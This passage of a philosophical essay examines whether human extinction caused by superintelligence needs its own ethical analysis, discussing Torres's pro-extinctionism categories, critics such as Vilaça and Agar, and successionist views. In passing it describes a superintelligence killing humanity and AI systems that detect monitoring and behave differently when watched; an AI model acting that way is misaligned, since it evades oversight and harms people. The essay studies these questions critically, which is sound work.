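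Daniel Faggella's approval of AI successors is conditional. According to the description of his podcast in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, his episode with Sutton, the show is about "what's after man" and how we should "define and create a worthy successor". The word "worthy" implies that some successors would not be good enough, presumably including a paperclip maker. But a worthy successor could run the world while humans lived on in it, so wanting to create one is compatible with either human survival or extinction. The description does not state a position on violence.

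Torres (2025), in *Call for Abstracts*, defines Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism as the view that AI or some other posthuman "ought to replace our species in the coming decades". Moravec roughly fits this definition. Sutton and Page fit it less well, though Torres names them as endorsing the view "or something similar". Torres also mentions that the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether humanity should survive, but this does not amount to endorsing the view.

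### How the positions compare

The table compares attitudes to terminal extinction (*Homo sapiens* disappears), final extinction (it disappears without successors) and phyletic extinction (it changes into a new species). The entries for the Broad definition are based on the assumption that the successors have enough moral status and a close enough link to us to count as humanity.

| Position | Terminal | Final | Phyletic | Label, Narrow definition | Label, Broad definition |
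|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benatar | Favours, without killing | Favours | No gain if the new species suffers | Pro-extinctionist | Pro-extinctionist |
| Knutsson | Less bad than survival if nothing replaces us | Less bad than survival | Outside his claim | Pro-extinctionist in a weak sense | The same |
| Voluntary Human Extinction Movement | Favours, without killing | Favours | No gain if the new species is as destructive | Pro-extinctionist | Pro-extinctionist |
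| Gaia Liberation Front | Favours, by killing | Favours | No gain if the new species is as destructive | Pro-extinctionist | Pro-extinctionist |
| Shiller | Favours, without force, once better successors exist | Opposes | Prefers building new beings | Pro-extinctionist | Not pro-extinctionist |
| Moravec | Favours replacement by machines | Opposes | Not his main route | Pro-extinctionist | Not pro-extinctionist |
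| Page, as others report him | Unclear | Apparently opposes | Unclear | Neutralist or pro-extinctionist | Not pro-extinctionist |
| Sutton | Accepts as a possible result | Apparently opposes | Accepts augmented heirs | Closest to neutralist | Not pro-extinctionist |
| Faggella | Unclear | Apparently opposes | Unclear | Unclear | Not pro-extinctionist |
| Toby Ord | Apparently accepts, through transformation | Opposes | Welcomes | Neutralist, according to Torres | Opposes extinction |

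Traditional pro-extinctionist views count as pro-extinctionist under both definitions of humanity, because their holders want no successors. The replacement view counts as pro-extinctionist only if the definition excludes our artificial successors. If Shiller's artificial creatures count as humanity, he is proposing that humanity should have a different kind of descendant rather than come to an end.

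### Are transhumanists and longtermists "extinction neutralists"?

Torres argues that few people state the replacement view openly, but far more sympathise with it. In Truthdig, they introduce the term "extinction neutralism" for indifference to whether *Homo sapiens* survives once posthumans exist. They place nearly all transhumanists and longtermists somewhere between neutralism and outright pro-extinctionism. According to the Salon article, these movements aim to avoid final and normative extinction, but not terminal extinction as such.

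Torres's main example is Ord, who writes that reaching our full potential would probably involve "us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today", and that preserving humanity forever as it is now might squander most of that potential. The transhumanist Ben Goertzel allows for some "legacy humans" in a posthuman world, but Torres thinks their survival would matter as little there as the white rhino's does to today's economy. Torres expects the posthumans to get rid of these humans, who would use up resources that the posthumans could put to better use. Torres concludes that neutralism is "essentially indistinguishable from pro-extinctionism in practice".

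This argument is strongest against people who accept only the total view. Suppose a thousand people in a valley use enough energy to run a million equally happy digital minds. A strict totalist can't be neutral about replacing the people with digital minds, because the world would then contain more value. A totalist would be neutral only if humans and posthumans turned resources into well-being equally efficiently, which hardly anyone expects.

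Many longtermists, however, also believe in rights or in limits on what people may do for the sake of the future. They can be neutralists about the species, thinking it would not matter in itself if it ended, and still condemn anyone who killed the people in the valley or made them infertile. Similarly, someone may not mind whether Cornish survives as a language but would be appalled if a government punished children for speaking it.

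This also helps distinguish neutralists from pro-extinctionists in practice. If the people in the valley want to stay human and have children, a neutralist has no objection, while a pro-extinctionist would prefer them to stop. The difference may disappear if nobody is willing to make the sacrifices needed to protect the valley, and Torres is right that indifference would then be dangerous. But critics should then accuse neutralists of being careless about a foreseeable result, not of wanting it.

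Ord also describes "us" being transformed, not replaced by others. Someone who wants a sharper memory and another hundred years of healthy life does not wish for anyone to disappear. If everyone made similar choices for long enough, *Homo sapiens* might end by phyletic extinction without anyone dying early. The Narrow definition counts both the transformation Ord hopes for and a massacre by machines as human extinction, which is a reason not to judge an outcome's morality by whether it counts as extinction.

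Torres could reply that such choices might not stay voluntary. If nearly all the children in a school had enhanced memories, parents who refused the treatment would leave their own child at the bottom of the class. This is a serious objection to the pressure an enhancement race would create, but not to the wish for a better memory.

Torres's own definitions also count against the broader accusation. In the quoted passages, Ord does not say that posthumans *ought* to replace *Homo sapiens*, let alone in the coming decades, and Torres concedes that Ord never calls for our species to expire. In Truthdig, Torres defines "humanists" like themself as people who oppose replacement "within the next few centuries or millennia". Ord's vision covers millions of years or more, so he and Torres might disagree more about how soon and by what means our species may change than about whether it should last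 forever.

Torres has better evidence about effective accelerationists, who want superintelligent AI as soon as possible. One issue of their newsletter says they don't want to get rid of humans and calls human flourishing a core value, while another says the ideology "isn't human-centric". Truthdig suggests the denial may be marketing, but the statements are compatible if the movement values human flourishing without insisting that those who flourish always be human, which is roughly what Torres means by neutralism.

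### Vilaça on composition and eugenics

Vilaça accuses Torres of the fallacy of composition, inferring that what is true of each member of a group is true of the group as a whole. He is criticizing a footnote that treats transhumanism, longtermism and several other movements as a bundle that one might call pro-extinctionist. Torres is more careful there than Vilaça suggests, writing only that one "might wish to classify versions of" these movements this way. In the article on health care ethics, Torres is similarly cautious, saying that creating posthumanity "could be seen as" a form of pro-extinctionism.

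The claim in Truthdig about nearly everyone in these movements is more open to criticism, but its mistake would be a hasty generalisation, not a fallacy of composition. Torres quotes Moravec, Page, Shiller and a few others, but these quotations don't show what a typical longtermist thinks. Vilaça similarly complains that Torres's article bases its picture of transhumanists on two texts by Bostrom. A survey asking longtermists about the people in the valley would be much better evidence.

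Vilaça also objects to the word "eugenics". In another footnote, Torres objects to the "digital eugenics" that Lavazza and Vilaça's paper on artificial successors "explores", and elsewhere describes digital eugenicists as people who want to eliminate biology entirely. Vilaça is defending his own work, but he is right that this description does not fit it. He and Lavazza start from an extinction that nobody can prevent and ask what we could save. They recommend neither extinction nor replacement. Torres writes only that the paper "explores" digital eugenics, not that they advocate it, but a reader could easily miss the difference.

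The word "eugenics" suits Shiller's proposal better. He would replace human beings with artificial beings, and he compares this to the principle that parents should select the child with the best prospects, which critics have often called eugenic. Like the eugenicists of the twentieth century, he thinks some kinds of people should exist instead of others because their lives would go better. But much of what made eugenics monstrous was that governments sterilised and killed people against their will, and Shiller rejects force. Anyone who calls his proposal eugenics still has to explain what would be wrong with it if everybody agreed to it.

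## Arguments for and against a separate analysis

Philosophers developed most views about extinction, from Narveson's to Benatar's, without superintelligence in mind, yet each implies a verdict on extinction caused by superintelligence. This is a reason to doubt that such extinction needs a separate analysis. A separate analysis could mean new categories of extinction, new sources of value or wrongness, or only different verdicts from familiar principles, and an argument against one of these may not apply to the others.

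### Cause-neutrality

The argument from cause-neutrality has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral principles assess deaths, losses, outcomes and acts.
2. The cause of an extinction matters only if it makes a difference to one of these.
3. Ordinary moral concepts can describe all the deaths, losses, outcomes and acts in an extinction caused by superintelligence.
4. So the ethics of such an extinction needs no new principle.

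Torres's 2025 article is good evidence for the third premise because it applies all three families of views to superintelligence without adding a principle. Torres lists what further-loss theorists think extinction would destroy, then says these views concern extinction in general but "also apply to the particular case" of superintelligence. Fanciullo likewise presents the debate over what makes extinction bad as a dispute about which values would be lost, without mentioning the cause.

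Vilaça complains that Torres adds little to the consensus view, because Torres concludes that nearly everyone would find the mass murder of humanity extremely bad. Torres also concludes that people disagree about why it would be bad, but a defender of cause-neutrality would not expect the study of a new cause to reveal much more than that.

However, Torres's task was easier because, before discussing further losses, Torres limits the question to a superintelligence that "would not be valuable in a moral sense". For most further-loss theorists, such a machine hardly differs from an asteroid as a cause of extinction. The same principles also apply to a morally valuable machine, but they can then give very different results.

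It matters who did the killing, but a principle can distinguish murder from accident without mentioning machines. Similarly, the law of homicide does not need a new offence for each new poison, though a court may need a toxicologist to help apply the existing law. Cause-neutrality is a strong argument against new sources of value or wrongness, but it allows that the same principles may give different verdicts when superintelligence is the cause. The argument applies equally to genetic engineering, uploading and alien invasion.

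### Superintelligence as a charismatic threat

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, accept that superintelligence is possible and perhaps imminent, but think people may worry about it too much. The sociologist Max Weber called leaders charismatic when people credited them with exceptional powers, and they extend the word to threats. Their main example is Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. They compare Skynet to the Siberian tiger, which gets far more public concern than the sandy blind mole-rat, although both are endangered.

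Their argument is roughly this:

1. People have a "finite pool of worry", as the psychologist Elke Weber puts it.
2. Superintelligence takes a larger share of the pool than the evidence supports, because it makes a good story.
3. So less charismatic threats, such as climate change, get too little.

The argument counts against a separate ethical analysis only if such an analysis would make people worry even more. Vilaça comes close to saying that it would when he suggests that the threat's charisma may have captured Torres.

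Agar and Vilaça quote a sentence from Elke Weber that is about attention, not worry. Someone who spends an evening reading about AI has less time for climate reports but need not be less worried about the climate. Agar and Vilaça also note that eight billion people can divide the worrying among themselves, so the limit is less strict for humanity than for one person.

Agar and Vilaça distinguish intrinsic causes of worry, which are new evidence about a threat, from extrinsic ones, which add no evidence. For example, the television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus nearly wipes out humanity, may frighten people, but no species in the relevant group of fungi infects mammals. They do not estimate the risk from superintelligence, so they can show that films influence how much people worry, but not that people worry too much.

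They concede that ChatGPT was a reason to worry "a bit more", but add that a language model is very unlike Skynet, since the web pages it learns from are unlikely to contain nuclear launch codes. This point is less reassuring now that AI systems also work as agents, which run programs and carry out long tasks on computers.

A scenario's charisma can also make people worry too little. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give, including by making dangerous technologies easier to create, rather than a rogue machine. Many people dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue machine implausible, which he considers a mistake.

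How much worry a threat deserves also depends on how bad it would be, and that is an ethical question. Suppose superintelligence has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, and climate change has a 50% chance of killing 200 million. The expected deaths are 80 million and 100 million, so an equivalence theorist who goes by expected deaths would put climate change first. A further-loss theorist who gives great weight to future generations would put superintelligence first, unless the machines' own future would make up for the loss. Answering Agar and Vilaça's question about how to allocate worry therefore requires this kind of analysis, even though their argument might seem to discourage it.

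The charisma argument is not about categories, values or verdicts. It would count just as much against a separate analysis of alien invasion, one of the paper's own examples of a threat that deserves little worry. It also applies to genetic engineering and uploading, insofar as films make people worry about them without adding evidence.

### The demand for evidence

Vilaça also objects that Torres judges scenarios that are only imagined. He calls this an "epistemic gap", and the objection could run as follows:

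1. The verdict on an extinction depends on its details. Torres agrees, at least for equivalence views, on which the details of Going Extinct are "paramount".
2. We have no evidence about the details of an extinction caused by superintelligence.
3. So we cannot support any verdict on it.

The investor Marc Andreessen goes further and argues that claims of existential risk from AI yield no testable predictions, so they are religious speculation and not science. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) summarises his argument from a podcast interview.

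The conclusion does not follow if the verdict is conditional, as Torres's verdicts are, because a conditional verdict does not depend on how likely the condition is to be met. For example, a couple writing a will can decide who should raise their children if they both die, without knowing how likely that is.

Evidence still helps us choose which conditional verdicts are worth working out, and by 2026 there was some evidence beyond films. Chin and colleagues argue that AI far below the level of superintelligence can cause people to lose control to varying degrees, and that the potential for this already exists. They also report that Meta's safety policy covers AI systems that can tell when someone is testing or monitoring them, and that behave differently when monitored. This means that Meta considers such systems worth looking for, not that it has found any. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*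 pairs thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong with things that have already happened. These precedents can make a mechanism more credible, although none of them ended in human extinction.

All this evidence concerns control. It does not show whether a superintelligence would be conscious or what it would do with the planet, and for many views these details matter most. Vilaça's objection therefore counts against flatly claiming that extinction by superintelligence would be better or worse than extinction by a pandemic, but not against only saying what the answer would depend on. Lavazza and Vilaça's own proposal for artificial heirs also starts from a hypothetical extinction, which does not make it worthless.

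The demand for evidence is no easier to meet for mind uploading or alien invasion than for superintelligent AI. It is easier to meet for genetic engineering, because a scientist in China announced in 2018 that twins had been born from embryos he had edited.

### When the killer is also the successor

A more promising argument for a separate analysis is that the thing that kills humanity may also take its place:

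1. How bad an extinction is depends partly on what exists afterwards.
2. A virus or an asteroid that killed everyone would not take humanity's place.
3. A superintelligence that killed everyone might.
4. So to judge extinction by superintelligence, we must assess the killer as a possible successor.

Equivalence theorists reject the first premise, at least where the successors' lives would be good. For others, a surviving superintelligence casts doubt on claims about extinction that seem safe when the cause is a pandemic. Anders wrote that extinction would make everyone who had ever lived die a "second death", because nobody would remember them, but a superintelligence that kept our archives might remember them better than we do. The philosopher Peter Singer and two co-authors, whom Torres quotes, thought the worst thing about extinction was that there would be no future generations, but there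 might be generations of machines. Lavazza and Vilaça think that humans have absolute intrinsic value as "sentient, conscious and rational entities", a description that some machines might also fit.

These examples show that it matters what succeeds humanity, but they don't show that it matters whether the successor killed humanity. Two hypothetical Earths with identical societies of happy machines can test this. On one, a natural pandemic killed all humans despite the machines' efforts to save them, and the machines carried on. On the other, the machines killed all humans. The second history is clearly worse because it contains eight billion murders, but it is less clear whether the society that follows is worth less.

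A total utilitarian must count the machines' happiness equally on both Earths. Someone who thinks happiness is good only when it is deserved could count it for less on the second Earth, just as many legal systems stop a murderer from inheriting the victim's money. But this would apply only to the machines that took part in the killing, not to those built a century later.

Even on that view, the new verdict comes from an old principle about desert, which also applies to human conquerors. A new category is also unnecessary. Torres's scheme can already classify every such case, though one could add a label for whether the successor was the killer. The combination of killer and successor may not be new either. Some researchers think *Homo sapiens* helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction, and we now live where they did.

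### The responsibility of the AI and its makers

The killer might also be morally responsible:

1. An agent that understands moral reasons and can act on them is responsible for what it does.
2. A superintelligence might be such an agent, but a virus or an asteroid could not be.
3. So extinction by superintelligence might be murder committed by the superintelligence itself.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) predicts that any extinction caused by AI would result from "unconscious optimization" rather than vengeance or war. Like a flood, such a system would probably not be to blame for the deaths it caused.

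*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the argument from superintelligence to danger assumes that great intelligence does not imply benevolence. A tradition going back to Kant holds that more rational beings understand morality better and are better able to act on it. If so, a superintelligence that killed everyone probably lacked the understanding that responsibility requires. But many human murderers know that murder is wrong, so understanding morality does not guarantee acting on it.

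If the superintelligence were morally responsible, the extinction would be murder, but so would an extinction caused by a sect that deliberately released a pathogen. The AI case is unusual because people would have made the murderer. After a natural pandemic, we might blame governments for being unprepared, but nobody for the virus. If a sect engineered and released the virus, the sect would bear all the blame, because a virus cannot be blamed. A laboratory that accidentally let an engineered virus escape would be guilty of recklessness or negligence. Developers who lost control of a superintelligence would resemble the laboratory, except that the superintelligence might itself be guilty of murder.

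Developers who doubt that they can control a superintelligence are less able to pass on the blame for what it does. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, as Agar and Vilaça report, cites his own children as a reason to doubt that we can "fully control any intelligent agent". We do not usually blame parents for the crimes of their adult children, or a shop for a stabbing with a kitchen knife it sold. But a shop that had good reason to expect a stabbing should not have sold the knife, and developers who know they may be unable to control a superintelligence have a similar reason not to build it.

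Some AI developers have described the danger themselves. Torres quotes Sam Altman, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman co-founded OpenAI the same year. If his company built a system that killed everyone, he could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger. He might argue that someone less careful would otherwise have built it first. That is a better defence, but only if his company really was more careful. Even if the machine were fully responsible for the killing, its makers would not be excused, just as a hired killer's guilt does not excuse the client.

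People might also use an obedient AI to cause extinction deliberately. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which more people want to kill everyone, some of them to give AI a "fresh start" without human flaws. If they succeeded, the AI they used could also be humanity's successor, but only humans would be to blame for the extinction.

This argument comes closest to identifying a new source of wrongness, which is making a being that later commits murder. But the problem is older than AI. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist makes a creature that kills people. Murder and recklessness are also familiar wrongs, so the argument mainly supports different verdicts about who acted wrongly.

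### Effects beyond Earth

An expanding superintelligence could also affect more than humanity:

1. Most causes of human extinction would leave the rest of the universe alone and might let intelligent life evolve again on Earth.
2. A superintelligence could occupy the Earth permanently and spread to other stars.
3. It could then prevent intelligence from evolving here again and harm any civilisations elsewhere.
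4. So extinction by superintelligence could involve losses that most other extinctions would not.

If a virus killed only people, chimpanzees and crows would still have perhaps a billion years to evolve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some species would eventually have a future as valuable as the 500 trillion human lives in Sagan's estimate. The expected loss from the virus would then be 450 trillion lives. If an unconscious superintelligence covered the planet with factories, that chance would disappear and the loss would be the full 500 trillion. The difference of 50 trillion is more than 6,000 times the number of people alive today. But an asteroid that sterilised the Earth would have the same effect, so this part of the argument is not specific to AI.

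The effects on other stars could be much larger. Torres cites an estimate that the Milky Way could support 10<sup>45</sup> digital people per century. Longtermists use such figures to show how much humanity could lose, but a superintelligence could use the same stars. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so machines travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in about a million years. They might destroy any civilisation they met, as they had destroyed ours. Nobody has found another civilisation, so this harm is very uncertain.

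Harm to aliens would not strictly be part of what is bad about *human* extinction. A superintelligence could harm aliens without causing human extinction, for example by conquering the galaxy while keeping people in an enclosure, and Torres's consensus view covers only human suffering and deaths. But anyone who compares whole outcomes would have to count the alien victims. Equivalence theorists could count them too, for the same reasons they count human victims, although they would not count species that would have evolved on Earth but never did.

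Comparing a superintelligence that conquers the galaxy with humans who stay at home is also unfair. Human settlers would want the same stars, and people have often treated the inhabitants of newly discovered places badly, so aliens might have as much reason to fear us. The argument does show that, under familiar principles, extinction caused by a superintelligence could be much worse than extinction caused by a virus, but it gives no reason for a new category or a new kind of value.

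### Agreement in words only

People may agree that we should avoid human extinction without agreeing on what to avoid:

1. People mean different things by "humanity".
2. If an asteroid killed everyone and left no successor, humanity would be extinct on all the usual definitions.
3. If a superintelligence killed everyone and survived, humanity would be extinct on some definitions but not on others.
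4. So people who agree that AI must not cause human extinction may want different outcomes.

The rival definitions of "humanity" support the first premise, which does not depend on AI. The statement "I oppose human extinction" is clear enough when the subject is an asteroid, so Torres goes too far in calling it meaningless unless the speaker explains it.

Some people would welcome AI as humanity's successor. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a symposium in New York in September 2025 where many participants thought it wrong even to align AI with human values, because AI could become morally superior to us. The organiser, Faggella, told a guest who disagreed that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would be against him. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that such views will spread, because the risks of AI are painful to think about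 and it is less painful to believe that our replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable. This might explain why these views are attractive, but it does not show that they are false.

*The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes Altman as saying in May that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". Someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to last could agree with this, but so could someone who hopes the augmented people will eventually become a new species. Their agreement would be merely verbal, whereas people who say they want AI to replace us disagree openly with those who want *Homo sapiens* to last.

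Koçak and colleagues gathered more systematic evidence by using language models to break down what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* said about AI in nearly 500 episodes from 2018 to 2026. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and found that 82% of the more than 9,000 pairs were contradictory. They then looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a point of disagreement that did not depend on another.

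| Kind of disagreement | Average share of roots |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 25.7% |
| Current or past facts | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% |
| Definitions | About 4% (the remainder) |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. This seems to count against the verbal-agreement argument, since few of the disagreements come from values or definitions.

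But Koçak and colleagues compared only optimists with pessimists, so they never compared two pessimists who both said that AI must not cause extinction but meant different things by it. The guests also left about 40% of their definitions and value judgements unstated, so the language models had to infer them. The study is good evidence about why optimists and pessimists disagree, but it provides little evidence about whether people who seem to agree really do.

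Its supplement supports the argument more directly. Four optimists argued that machines could carry life and a human legacy beyond the Earth even if biological humans died. Two pessimists argued that machines would outlast biological humans and that the long-term future belonged to the machines. These forecasts are very similar, but only the optimists found the prospect hopeful. Six speakers are enough to show that such differences exist, but not that they are common.

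The verbal-agreement argument supports different verdicts, because the principle "avoid human extinction" can permit or forbid the same outcome, depending on whether it refers to terminal or final extinction. The argument does not require new categories, since people can already say which they mean.

### Which other causes the arguments cover

The table shows whether each argument for a separate analysis also applies to three other ways in which *Homo sapiens* might end.

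| Argument | Genetically engineered people | Uploaded people | Alien invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The killer may also be the successor | Yes, if they kill everyone else | Yes, if they kill everyone else | Yes, if they stay |
| The killer may be an agent that people made | Yes | Yes, if uploads are conscious or can otherwise be responsible | They may be agents, but people did not make them |
| The effects may reach beyond Earth | Yes, if they expand | Yes, if they expand | Yes, but they may already be expanding |
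| Agreement on avoiding extinction may be only verbal | Yes | Yes | Hardly, since the usual definitions exclude aliens |

Genetically engineered people could raise all four issues. But if they exterminated everyone else, hardly anyone would doubt that they were conscious, that they descended from us or that they could be guilty of murder, whereas all three would be open questions with a superintelligence.
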